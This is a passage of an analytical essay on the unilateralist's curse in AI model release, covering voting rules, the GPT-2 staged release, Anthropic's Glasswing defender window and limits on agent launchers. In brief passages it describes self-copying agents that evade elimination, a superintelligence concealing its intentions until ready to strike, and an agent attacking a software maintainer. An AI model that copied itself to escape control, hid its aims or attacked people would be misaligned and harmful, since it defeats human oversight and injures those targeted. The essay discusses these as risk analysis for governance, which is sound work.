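Alexander's argument about the six-month lead assumes that companies will have learned how to make their own models safe, which he says nobody currently knows how to do. If they haven't learned by the time a dangerous open model appears, the stronger closed models won't be reliable defenders, though people could still use them to find and fix software flaws.

The lead also has to extend to every place that needs defending, because an agent can attack other companies even if the best-defended ones are safe. If 1,000 organizations each independently have a 99.9% chance of fixing a flaw in time, the chance that all of them do is only 37%. With 10,000 organizations, it is practically zero. Similarly, in Varian's model, adding defenders makes a system less reliable when security depends on the weakest defender and defenders' costs of protecting the system differ.

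This weakest-link argument applies better to eliminating an agent than to preventing a catastrophe. A break-in at one small company is not a disaster for the world, and a power station's security depends mostly on its own defenses. But to eliminate an agent that copies itself, people have to find every copy, much as eradicating a disease means eliminating it in every country. Air and colleagues point out that there is no single place to contain such an agent. The more places it can hide, the more its elimination depends on how well the least carefully searched place is checked.

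Defenders don't know in advance how much security will be enough, and this uncertainty also does more harm when the outcome depends on the least secure defender. *All It Takes Is One* (2021) reports experiments in which people chose how much to contribute to a public good that required an unknown minimum. The uncertainty did not reduce contributions when the group's total decided the result, but groups were much less likely to reach the minimum when the lowest contribution decided it, because nobody could make up for one person who gave too little.

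The lead can also shrink, as UK AISI found it had on cyber tasks, and it can differ between abilities. On Air and colleagues' test, Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released only two months before the results came out. But Claude Opus 4.6 did much better than either. A defender using GPT-5.4 who assumed a six-month lead over every open model would have been wrong about this ability.

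Even if defenders keep a steady lead, they get the same few months to prepare for each new open model, while launchers can keep using all the earlier ones. A defense that stops the first agent also has to stop later ones, which may have better models, more money, or launchers who have learned from previous failures. Alexander also doubts that a superintelligent system would give any warning. He expects it to hide its intentions until it was ready to strike, as Japan did before Pearl Harbor, so he thinks waiting for the first sign would be too late.

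## Holding back, voting and vetoes among those able to act

Defenders may be unable to stop an agent after its launch, so it matters whether the people who could release a model or launch an agent can restrain themselves beforehand. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" for actors who care about the common good and could each take or block a step alone. Each of them should become less likely to do so, by just enough to offset the curse. The principle still permits lone acts and aims to remove only the surplus that the curse produces.

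Actors can follow the principle by sharing what they know, adjusting their own beliefs to allow for the curse, or keeping their beliefs but letting the group decide what to do.

### Sharing information

In the basic model, if five developers each act on their own estimate, there is a 57.8% chance that at least one of them makes a release with V* = −1. If they pool their estimates and act on the average, the chance is 1.3%, because the errors largely cancel.

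Sharing evidence is the best of the three ways, but it often isn't possible. The actors may not know who the others are. Whether to share the evidence can also be the very question they disagree about, since a developer that explains to its rivals exactly how its model helps with a pathogen has already spread some of the danger. Even people who have seen the same facts often disagree.

Whom an actor consults also matters. According to Armstrong, when critics challenged researchers who were making flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them, the researchers tended to rely on internal reviews and on reviewers with priorities similar to their own. A developer that discusses a release only with people who want it to happen learns little about why others would decline.

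### Judging as if everyone else had declined

An actor who can't talk to the others can still reason about them. Its decision makes a difference only if all the others have held back, and they will have done so because their estimates of the release's value were lower. The actor should therefore judge the value of releasing the model on the assumption that its own estimate is the highest. Sensible bidders at auctions do something similar when they bid less than they think the item is worth.

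In their 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues work out how much caution this requires. They assume that the values of initiatives follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that actors' errors do too. Each of N actors goes ahead only if its estimate exceeds a threshold T. The group's expected gain is then

∫ V · P(V) · [1 − F(T − V)^N] dV

where P(V) is how common initiatives of value V are, and the part in square brackets is the chance that at least one actor goes ahead. The best threshold is the T that makes this gain largest. It is 0 for a single actor, 0.54 for two and 1 for four.

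The threshold rises because other actors' lower estimates are evidence that an initiative is worth less. Most initiatives have values near zero, so an estimate of exactly 1 is probably somewhat too high, and an actor deciding alone should expect a true value of about 0.5. If the actor also learns that three equally good judges all estimated below 1, the expected value falls to zero. With four actors, the threshold is therefore 1, where going ahead is no better than holding back.

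At V* = −1, the threshold cuts the chance that at least one of four actors goes ahead from 49.9% to 8.8%. But it also makes them miss some good initiatives. At V* = +1, it raises the chance that none of the four acts from less than 0.1% to 6.25%.

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do this calculation in practice. It requires an actor to know roughly how many others there are, how large their errors are, and that they are using the same threshold. Few people can even put a single number on the value of releasing a model. It is easier to know which way to adjust than by how much. An actor who finds that others in the same position have all declined should want a much better reason to go ahead than the first actor to consider it.

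### What rational actors would do

The threshold is a rule the actors would choose together. Game theory can instead be used to work out what each actor would do if all of them reasoned this way separately. The mathematics comes from the study of juries. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, analyzed juries that must be unanimous to convict, so any one juror can prevent a conviction. Release has the same structure, because a group keeps a model private only if every member holds back.

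Suppose a release is equally likely to be good or bad, and releasing a bad model does as much harm as withholding a good one. Each of 15 developers gets an independent private signal, favorable or unfavorable, that is right 75% of the time. The naive rule is to release whenever the signal is favorable. If the other 14 follow this rule and none of them has released, all 14 must have had unfavorable signals. A developer with a favorable signal should then estimate about a one in 1.6 million chance that the release is good, so it should hold back. The naive rule is therefore not an equilibrium, because a developer can do better by departing from it when the others follow it.

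But holding back regardless of the signal isn't an equilibrium either. If everyone always holds back, a developer learns nothing about the others' signals from their restraint. A developer with a favorable signal is then 75% sure that the release is good, and should go ahead.

The symmetric solution, in which all the developers use the same strategy, lies between these two. Each developer with a favorable signal releases with some probability x, chosen so that a developer who assumes the others have held back is indifferent between releasing and not. With n developers and signals that are right with probability p, the formula is

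x = (r − 1) / (rp − (1 − p)), where r = (p / (1 − p))^(1/(n − 1))

Suppose 15 developers independently judge whether a release would be good, each with probability p = 0.75 of being right, and each one who favors release goes ahead with probability x = 14.5%. The group then releases a bad agent 43% of the time, compared with 98.7% under the naive rule, where every developer who favors release goes ahead. It fails to release a good agent 18% of the time.

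Adding more developers hardly changes these figures, because each one releases less often and the expected number who release stays about the same. As the number of developers grows without limit, the chance of a bad release approaches 1 − (1/3)^0.5, or 42%, and the chance of missing a good one approaches (1/3)^1.5, or 19%. Rational actors therefore avoid the near-certain bad release of the naive model. But if good and bad releases are equally common, they still get about 31% of decisions wrong, compared with 25% for a single developer following its own signal.

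This comparison favors a rule that Bostrom and colleagues mention partly as a curiosity, under which only the tallest person able to act may decide. The rule is also an equilibrium in the example. If the tallest developer has held back, its signal was unfavorable, and another developer's favorable signal only cancels this out, leaving even odds and no reason to release. Without such a rule, the group lacks a way to agree on who decides.

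People seem to reason roughly as the theory predicts. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six people made jury-style decisions. When conviction required unanimity, many voted to convict even though their private information pointed to innocence, presumably because they realized their vote mattered only if everyone else voted to convict. The group decisions fit the theory less well than the individual votes did.

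### Majority votes and vetoes

An actor can defer to the group without any of this reasoning. They can still believe that a release would be good while accepting the group's decision against it, an approach Bostrom and colleagues describe as "comply in action, defy in thought".

They suggest three norms of this kind. Actors can follow existing laws and customs that discourage lone action. For example, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangers after publication of two studies in the early 2000s that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons. If no suitable institution exists, the actors can hold a majority vote and abide by it. If they can't communicate, each can imagine such a vote and go ahead only if it would pass. Even a poor guess about the others' views helps, as long as the most optimistic actors realize they are unusually optimistic.

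The table compares rules for five developers with independent errors. The threshold of 1.13 comes from applying the 2013 formula to five actors.

| Rule | Chance of a bad release (V* = −1) | Chance of missing a good one (V* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may release | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| Two must be in favor | 18.1% | 0.3% |
| One named developer decides | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Each uses a threshold of 1.13 | 8.0% | 5.2% |
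| Majority vote | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Average of all five estimates | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| All must consent | 0.01% | 57.8% |

A majority vote does almost as well as pooling the estimates and needs much less information. Requiring a developer to find just one other developer who agrees cuts the chance of a bad release by more than two-thirds and prevents almost no good releases.

Requiring unanimous consent reverses the curse, because the most pessimistic developer then decides. That developer will block a good release as often as the most optimistic one would have made a bad release. This is the spoiler problem, and with ten developers, vetoes block 82% of releases at V* = +1. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, although national interest explains some of those vetoes better than honest disagreement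 does.

The principle of conformity therefore applies to vetoes too. A veto holder should ask what a release is worth assuming everyone else wants it. With four veto holders, each should block only if its own estimate is below −1, the negative of the threshold for acting.

Unanimity may do better than this arithmetic suggests. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* argues that unanimity works well for juries if jurors can talk before they vote and a split jury leads to a mistrial rather than an acquittal. A blocked release is more like a mistrial than a final verdict, because the developers can consider it again when they know more. But they lose its benefits in the meantime, and a member determined to block it can do so every time.

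Voting reduces error much less when developers' errors are partly shared. If half the variance of their errors is shared, a majority of five approves a bad release at V* = −1 about 11% of the time, compared with 3% if their errors are independent. Adding more voters could not bring the rate below about 8%.

### GPT-2: one copy withheld and one published

OpenAI's release of GPT-2, a model that writes text, is the best-documented test of whether AI developers defer to one another. In February 2019 OpenAI published the smallest version and held back three larger ones, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce disinformation. It planned to release the rest in stages, which could work only if other groups able to build a similar model also held back. Shevlane interviewed many of the people who had to decide for *Artefacts of Intelligence*.

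One of them was Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany. In June 2019 he announced that he had copied the largest version, which has 1.5 billion weights, and would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on the copy, with around $43,000 worth of free computing power from Google. He liked the idea of doing something forbidden, and at first he assumed that OpenAI was withholding the model out of greed.

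Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team, called Leahy and described in more detail how people might misuse the model, citing Russia's disinformation campaign during its annexation of Crimea. The call changed some of Leahy's beliefs, but he still leaned toward publishing. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that AI developers needed a norm of caution before they built much more dangerous systems. Leahy changed his mind at once, because he didn't want to be known as the first person to break such a norm.

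In an *Addendum* to his posts, Leahy admitted that his copy was much worse than OpenAI's model, and probably less dangerous than the small version OpenAI had already published. He still held it back because the flaws looked easy to fix, someone might use his copy as a shortcut to a better one, and publishing it would have undermined his message. His restraint therefore prevented little direct harm, but it was meant to protect the precedent.

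Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did publish a copy of the largest version in August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the original. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to copy, and that it wasn't, since two students with no experience of language modeling had copied it. They estimated the cost at about $50,000 of computing power. They thought publication would help defenders because many others could make such a copy and because these models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text.

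According to Shevlane, the students had written to GPT-2's creators with technical questions and received no reply, and they did not consult OpenAI's policy team before publishing. Nobody seems to have presented them with the argument that persuaded Leahy. It might not have persuaded them, since they had thought about the risks and had their own reasons for publishing. But the two outcomes may have differed partly because only Leahy happened to get a phone call.

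The Israeli company AI21 thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about it. This is almost exactly what it means to comply in action and defy in thought. Hugging Face also held back a larger model, partly because it thought publishing would be unfair to OpenAI. Nvidia withheld the weights of a model larger than GPT-2, and an OpenAI employee attributed this to fear of bad publicity. In September the software company Salesforce published a model slightly larger than GPT-2, arguing that voluntary restraint by scientists was not an adequate way to govern misuse.

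GPT-2 thus comes closer to the unilateralist's curse than ChaosGPT or the matplotlib agent did, because several groups declined to publish before others went ahead. But some of those who declined did so for reasons other than the harm, and it isn't clear that publication was a mistake. OpenAI itself published the largest version in November 2019, explaining that it had kept to its schedule, even though larger models were already public, to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. It reported that month that the feared flood of disinformation had not materialized. Willison (2024) notes in *GPT-2 five years later* that by 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

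Most of these groups also followed a different norm from the principle of conformity, deferring to OpenAI, the developer most worried about this model, rather than to a majority. If every developer must wait whenever one of them is worried, the most pessimistic developer has a veto. Leahy thought most people who responded to his announcement wanted him to publish. They weren't a fair sample of those able to copy the model, but an imagined vote might well have favored publication.

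Companies found it easier to hold back than universities did. Shevlane points out that companies review papers before publication and can stop their staff from publishing, whereas a university has little power over its researchers. This suggests that norms of restraint will work better among a few large developers than among thousands of people running agents at home.

### Withholding decisions in 2026

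The Decoder compares the GPT-2 decision with Anthropic's choice in 2026 not to release its Claude Mythos Preview model to the public. The evidence of danger was much stronger for Mythos, which had found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers. Anthropic warned American officials before it announced the model, according to Fortune (2026). But Anthropic made the decision itself, and some security experts disagreed with it because they wanted every defender to have the model, not just the company's chosen partners. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab said that, whatever the right decision was, the public was relying on a few private actors who weren't accountable to it.

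His criticism applies to withholding a model as much as to releasing one. When a company withholds a model that others would have published, it alone decides the matter until a rival catches up. Sharing information with officials gives the company better evidence, but the company still makes the decision by itself.

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because of the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) called this possibly the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. It also reported that Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, then weakened that promise in February 2026. Both companies set their own limits, which did not depend on what other developers thought.

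### Does history favor mavericks?

The best-known objection to the principle is that it would have stopped people we now admire. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that following the principle would have made history go better. Their main example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study that revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought he shouldn't leak them, so if he had followed an imagined vote among them, he would have kept quiet. The 2013 version of their paper gives the example of Galileo, who might have had to obey the Catholic Church under the principle.

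They reply that people may remember lone acts that turned out well more readily than those that turned out badly. They also suggest imagining a vote among a wider group. Many outsiders would probably have voted for Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds that many of the people who could have leaked the papers had taken part in what they revealed, so those people were hardly judging by the common good alone.

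Their most important reply is that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting other pressures, such as too much deference to authority among scholars. They think this deference has weakened since the Enlightenment, at least in science, where people now win prizes for being first. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* counters that loyalty to one's group, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways of doing things still hold people back, and that a general rule of conformity would only add to these pressures.

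Which side is right depends on the field. In AI the pressure seems to favor publication, so a maverick is at least as likely to be someone who holds back as someone who releases. Leahy told Shevlane that the default norm among researchers in 2019 was "publish everything or we will make fun of you", and many researchers dismissed OpenAI's caution as a publicity stunt. Commercial competition has since added another reason to release.

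The historical examples also involve acts that people could correct or reverse. If Galileo had been wrong about the Earth's motion, other astronomers would have refuted him. Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who made colleagues wash their hands before treating women in childbirth, could have dropped the rule if it had failed. A developer can't reverse a release of model weights in the same way. The historical record is therefore a poor guide to such releases, because it consists mostly of acts whose failure a society could survive.

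Another commenter on the same post objects that every age has thought its own technology uniquely dangerous. The warning is fair, but it doesn't address the point about correction, which depends on what can be undone, not on how frightened people are. Irreversibility makes a mistaken release more serious, but it doesn't show that a release is harmful.

In the example with 15 developers, suppose wrongly releasing a model is nine times as bad as wrongly withholding it, because the developers can reconsider a refusal later. A developer should then release only if it is more than 90% sure that the release is good. One favorable signal makes it only 75% sure, so no developer should release on its own signal alone, whatever the others do. Only the group's combined signals can justify a release, and nine favorable signals out of 15 are enough. With that rule, the group would release 0.4% of bad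 models and withhold 5.7% of good ones. Even if a wrongful release were 99 times as bad, ten favorable signals would be enough.

An irreversible act therefore needs a larger majority, but no one should have a veto, because requiring all 15 to agree would block nearly 99% of good releases. These majorities assume independent signals, so developers who share sources of error should require larger ones.

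### Who gets a vote

A vote among those able to act can go wrong even if everyone votes honestly, because the ability to act often results from an earlier judgment. Suppose 100 companies consider building a dangerous kind of model with V* = −1, and only those that think it worthwhile, 16 on average, build it. If those 16 still hold the same opinions when they vote on releasing the model, they will approve it unanimously, although all 100 voting together would have rejected it 84 to 16. Real companies also build models they mean to keep private, so the distortion will usually be smaller, but it always biases the vote toward acting.

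Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem but do not settle it. They also consider giving a vote to everyone the decision will affect. In their example, two of three actors favor an initiative, but almost all of the millions of people it would affect oppose it. This argument is stronger for a release that nobody can reverse. But most of the people affected know little about the model, and their opinions may come from the same few sources.

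They also discuss a reason to exclude someone from a vote. If four countries agree to abide by the result, and a fifth wants to vote but will do as it likes regardless, the fifth influences the others without giving up anything. Excluding it seems fair and gives it a reason to commit to the result too. But the vote then leaves out the country whose action the others most need to prevent.

### Actors who ignore the norm

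Even a vote by a well-chosen electorate can't restrain someone who ignores the result. In the example with five developers, a majority vote reduces the chance of a bad release at V* = −1 to 3.1%. If four developers abide by the vote and the fifth releases whenever its own estimate is favorable, the chance rises to 17%. With two such holdouts, it is 29%. These holdouts mean well but trust their own judgment too much. The principle doesn't cover actors who want to cause harm.

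This objection is stronger when nobody can undo the damage a holdout does. The developers who followed OpenAI's lead in 2019, for example, could not recall the Brown students' copy.

Restraint by most people does even less to prevent launches. In the earlier example, with 10,000 people holding a model's weights, the chance of at least one launch in a year was 63%. If 9,000 of them adopt the norm and are a random sample of the group, the chance falls to 9.5%. But the people who adopt the norm are probably the ones who were least likely to launch. If none of the 9,000 would have launched anyway, the chance stays at 63%.

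## What withholding or staging access achieves

Even if some developer will eventually release a dangerous model, the others can delay the first release by withholding their own models. The delay helps if it gives defenders enough time to prepare and doesn't slow them more than it slows attackers.

### The wait for the first release

The formula for the curse covers a single occasion, but developers decide again with every new model, so it also helps to ask how long it will be until one of them releases. Suppose each developer releases at a constant rate. A rate of 0.5 a year means about a 4% chance of a release in any given month, and an average wait of two years. If the developers decide independently, their rates add up, and the average wait for the first release is

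W = 1 / (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N)

where rᵢ is the rate of developer i. Five developers with a rate of 0.5 each have a combined rate of 2.5 a year, so the average wait is 0.4 years, or almost five months.

| Developers holding back, out of five | Average wait | Chance of a release within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 months | 92% |
| 1 | 6 months | 86% |
| 2 | 8 months | 78% |
| 3 | 12 months | 63% |
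| 4 | 24 months | 39% |

A developer that holds back alone delays the first release by only about five weeks. If three others are already holding back, the same decision adds a year. Each developer therefore has more reason to hold back if it expects the others to.

The effect also depends on which developers hold back. Suppose one eager developer has a release rate of 2 a year and four cautious ones have a rate of 0.125 each. The combined rate is again 2.5, so the expected wait for the first release is about five months. If all four cautious developers promise never to release, the wait grows to six months. If only the eager one promises, it grows to two years.

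Real rates aren't constant. They rise when a strong model is ready and customers want it, and a frightening test result could lower all of them at once. The sum is still a useful check when a developer justifies its caution by the time it will gain, because that time depends mostly on what its least cautious rivals do.

### Marginal risk

Delaying a release affects only people who can't get a similar ability elsewhere. The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond what existing substitutes allow. A substitute may be a rival's model, a stolen copy or an independently developed model. If a government's hackers already have an equally good model, publishing another gives them little.

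Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that some groups find substitutes more easily than others, so a release has a different marginal effect on each. If each group finds a substitute at its own constant rate λ, as the paper assumes, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). This is also the share of the model's usefulness that an immediate release would add for that group by then.

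In Commey's starting values, sophisticated adversaries, such as states, organized criminals and well-funded competitors, find a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year, and ordinary defenders at a rate of 0.70. On average, that takes the adversaries about a year and the defenders about 1.4 years. After one year, 39% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would still lack a substitute, so a release would help the defenders slightly more. It would help opportunists most, because they have few resources, would hardly ever find a substitute, and so would gain nearly the whole ability.

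Most of the 10,000 possible launchers in the earlier example would probably be opportunists in this sense. So the argument that determined attackers will get the ability anyway is a weaker reason to release when the worry is that a careless or malicious person will launch an agent at home.

### Four ways to release a model

Commey compares four policies for a developer that has already trained a model with both harmful and useful applications. The developer can keep the model on its own machines and control access, give it to selected defenders first and publish the weights later (a defender-first window), publish the weights at once with safeguards, or publish them with almost none. Sophisticated adversaries can strip the safeguards from published weights, but he assumes the safeguards still deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, while also making the model 13% less useful to defenders.

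Controlled access makes everybody who isn't admitted look for a substitute. To compare the groups, Commey adds up the time each can expect to have the ability, counting later years for less. With a discount rate ρ, the total for a group is

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

At a rate of 0.35, a group that had the ability from the first day would score 2.86 years. Under controlled access, adversaries score 2.09 and defenders 1.90. On average, withholding gives adversaries this kind of advantage exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. At the rates assumed here for finding substitutes, defenders would still find one first 42% of the time.

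Adversaries may well find substitutes faster than defenders, since those with more to gain will try harder, and they can steal weights or buy access through intermediaries. But Commey also works through cases where a release helps adversaries more. If defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at 0.2, a release adds 3.7 times as much to adversaries' ability as to defenders' after one year. The same can happen even when adversaries find substitutes much faster, if the model is far more useful for attack than for defense.

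Commey also assigns each release a one-time irreversibility cost for losses that arise because nobody can recall the copies. It is 0.38 for weights with safeguards and 0.52 for weights without, in units that have no meaning outside the model. At a discount rate of 0.35, a single loss of 0.38 is equivalent to losing 0.133 every year forever. Controlled access can also cause losses that are hard to reverse, for example if intruders break into the provider or a government takes control of it. Commey first sets the irreversibility cost of controlled access to zero, then varies it.

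Withholding no longer affects a state adversary that already has a good substitute. In his estimates for that case, publishing with safeguards brings 0.26 a year more in general benefits than controlled access but adds 0.21 a year in opportunistic misuse. The net gain of 0.05 is less than the 0.133 a year for irreversibility, so the adversary's having the ability does not justify release unless release also improves defense by more than about 0.08 a year.

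With Commey's starting values, the best policy is to give defenders access first for 1.72 years, narrowly ahead of publishing with safeguards. Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year limit he imposed. He then tried 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen inputs, and each policy was best for some of them.

| Policy | Share of combinations where it is best | Conditions that favor it |
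|---|---|---|
| Weights published with safeguards | 43.6% | moderate misuse, fast substitution by adversaries |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | higher misuse, but wide access still valuable for defense |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | severe misuse, slow substitution by adversaries |
| Weights published with almost no safeguards | 6.8% | very low misuse |

These shares count points in ranges that Commey chose, so they aren't probabilities. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of cases when he narrows the ranges and in 32.3% when he widens them. The assumed benefits of openness change the ranking at least as much as the speed of substitution does, although the argument for release usually relies on that speed.

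The model comes from a single-author preprint, and its inputs are illustrative rather than measured. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long either side takes to find a substitute. He also models people who misuse an ability, not agents that run without control. An agent that copied itself could keep doing harm after the person who launched it had lost interest. That harm would count toward the irreversibility cost, and if that cost is large enough, controlled access is better than publication in the model no matter how fast adversaries find substitutes.

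### When a head start for defenders works

A defender-first window protects people only if the defenders finish their work before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Let μ be the rate at which a typical defender finishes, λ the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and τ the length of the window. The chance that the defender finishes at about time t is μe^(−μt), and the chance that adversaries still have nothing then is e^(−λt). Multiplying these and adding up over the whole window gives

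∫₀^τ μe^(−μt) · e^(−λt) dt = μ/(μ + λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The fraction in front is the chance that the defender beats the adversary if the window never closes. The part in brackets is the chance that one of them finishes before the window closes.

Suppose defenders take six months on average (μ = 2 per year), adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 per year, and the window lasts six months. With no time limit, a defender would have a 68% chance (2/2.95) of finishing before adversaries find a substitute. The chance that either event happens within the window is 77%. Multiplying the two gives the defender a 52% chance of finishing in time. Among many such defenders, about half on average would succeed.

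| Defenders' rate per year | Adversaries' rate per year | Window | Chance that a defender finishes in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 6 months | 52% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 12 months | 64% |
| 4 | 0.95 | 6 months | 74% |
| 2 | 2.95 | 6 months | 37% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 12 months | 11% |

Doubling the defenders' speed helps more than doubling the length of the window. The last row is Commey's own example, in which a year-long window is nearly worthless because the defenders are slow and the adversaries are fast. Even an unlimited window would barely improve the defenders' odds.

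The fourth row shows how the unilateralist's curse can shorten the window. Suppose adversaries find substitutes by their own efforts at a rate of 0.95 a year, and four rival developers might each publish a comparable model at a rate of 0.5 a year. The combined rate is 2.95 a year, and the chance falls from 52% to 37%. A company can decide how long to keep its own model private, but any of its rivals can end the head start by publishing a comparable one.

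The people a developer trusts with access can also leak it. Commey leaves out leaks from the selected defenders. In April 2026, a few members of a private forum reportedly got into Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the day testing opened, using one member's access as a contractor, according to tportal's *Anthropic priznao*.

### The windows for Mythos and Astra

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, is the clearest real case of a defender-first window. It gave Mythos Preview to a dozen launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software. In *Claude Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it added about 150 more organizations. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models of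 this class within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release theirs without safeguards.

The defenders found flaws faster than they fixed them. By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their own software. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) concluded that security was now limited by how quickly flaws could be verified, disclosed and patched, rather than by how quickly they could be found.

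Later figures are larger but no easier to interpret. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. By October, the number of patches had passed 9,300, based on figures from only 33 organizations, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026). In November, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 217 public fixes among the 37,966 findings on Anthropic's dashboard, or about 0.6%. That dashboard covers the open-source scans, not the partners' own code, and Anthropic had reported only a small part of the findings to maintainers. Even among the roughly 5,100 confirmed flaws reported to maintainers, only about 4% had a fix.

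These counts allow a rough guess at μ for open-source software, though how long maintainers had known about the flaws is also a guess. If they had known about the 530 serious flaws for a month on average by late May, 75 fixes imply a rate of about 1.8 a year, close to the 2 in the example. If they had known about the flaws in Garrity's count for three and a half months, the rate is about 0.15 a year. With the adversaries' rate at 0.95, a six-month window gives a chance of about 49% at the higher rate and 6% at the lower. The true rate for serious flaws is probably nearer the higher one, because Anthropic believes its count misses fixes that maintainers make without announcing them, and Garrity's includes minor flaws that nobody is in a hurry to fix.

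Some of the reports were also wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, analyzed 34 of the 45 reports he had received and found that 19 of the 34 described no vulnerability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Checking false reports takes time that maintainers need to fix real flaws before the window closes.

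In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust its data without releasing the details. If he is right, attackers already had substitutes, and releasing Mythos would have added little risk. Anthropic cites outside evidence against this, including the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. Both claims could be partly true, because finding flaws and carrying out a whole attack are different skills.

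Anthropic ended part of the window on June 9, 2026, about nine weeks after it began, by selling a public version called Fable 5. If a user asks for help with cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, a weaker model answers instead. This gave the public most of the model but reserved the dangerous part for vetted defenders. In October, Anthropic sorted vetted users into three tiers. The Defense tier covers work such as analyzing malicious software, and the Red Team tier adds authorized test attacks. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet organizations for the Specialized tier, which is for those that test power grids, flight systems and bank transfers.

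OpenAI similarly divided access by function with GPT-6 Astra. When it began offering the model in September 2026, the public version refused advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have the full cyber abilities. Unlike a window, this arrangement had no set date for giving everyone those abilities. It can last as long as the model stays on OpenAI's machines and no rival publishes an equally capable model.

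Neither company has published the weights, so both can still withdraw access. Head starts are less common with open models. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to all customers in July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI published the weights of Llama 3.1, R1 and gpt-oss on the day they announced the models.

### Limits on launchers after a release

Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer withhold access, but other companies can still make launches rarer or less harmful. Each measure they take changes at least one term in the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − ps)^M: the number of possible launchers (M), the chance that each launches an agent (p), or the chance that a launched agent succeeds (s).

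Companies that rent out computing power could check who their customers are and what they run. This would mostly lower M, because few people own the hardware that the largest models need. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, estimated that running Llama 3.1 405B takes at least eight specialized chips, which cost about $200,000 before the servers. Moonshot recommends at least 64 for Kimi K3. Nearly everyone else who wants to run such a model has to open an account with a cloud provider. Checks that kept out nine in ten possible launchers at random would help as much as nine in ten adopting a norm of restraint.

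Checks won't keep out a random sample of people, though. An optimistic launcher has nothing to hide and will pass, but the provider will know whom to call when the agent misbehaves, which lowers s. A malicious launcher can use a false name, stolen computers or a provider in a country without checks. Anyone can also avoid the checks by running a smaller model on their own hardware. Solaiman and colleagues point out that a small version of DeepSeek's R1 runs on a personal computer, where nobody else can easily monitor it. Qwen3.6-27B, which made working copies of itself in a third of Palisade's tests, needs only one powerful chip. Checks on rented computing therefore work best against huge models and large populations of agents.

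Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face can refuse to carry a model, or ask people to identify themselves before downloading it. Either measure also lowers M, but only among people who don't yet have the weights. Platforms that host agents' activity, such as GitHub, can affect s by closing an agent's accounts and limiting how much it can post. The agent MJ Rathbun needed a GitHub account to reach matplotlib. But an agent that breaks into servers and copies itself there doesn't need any platform's permission.

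Agent identifiers would tie each agent to a responsible person or company. They would lower p among reckless people, because somebody who expects to be held responsible has a personal reason not to launch. They would also lower s if banks, cloud companies and websites refused to deal with agents that lacked one. Scott Shambaugh, whom MJ Rathbun attacked, would have known whom to complain to. But a launcher can leave the identifier off, steal another agent's, or have the agent pose as a human. Identifiers do little unless the services an agent needs require them, and services that do will turn away some legitimate customers.

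The effects of the three limits multiply. With an average of one launch a year and s at 1 in 10, the chance of serious harm within a year was 9.5%. If the limits cut each of M, p and s in half, it falls to 1.2%. But if one possible launcher is determined and can get around all the limits, the chance stays at about 10% or more. These measures work well against people who would launch an agent out of carelessness or curiosity, who may account for most launches.

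### The case against withholding

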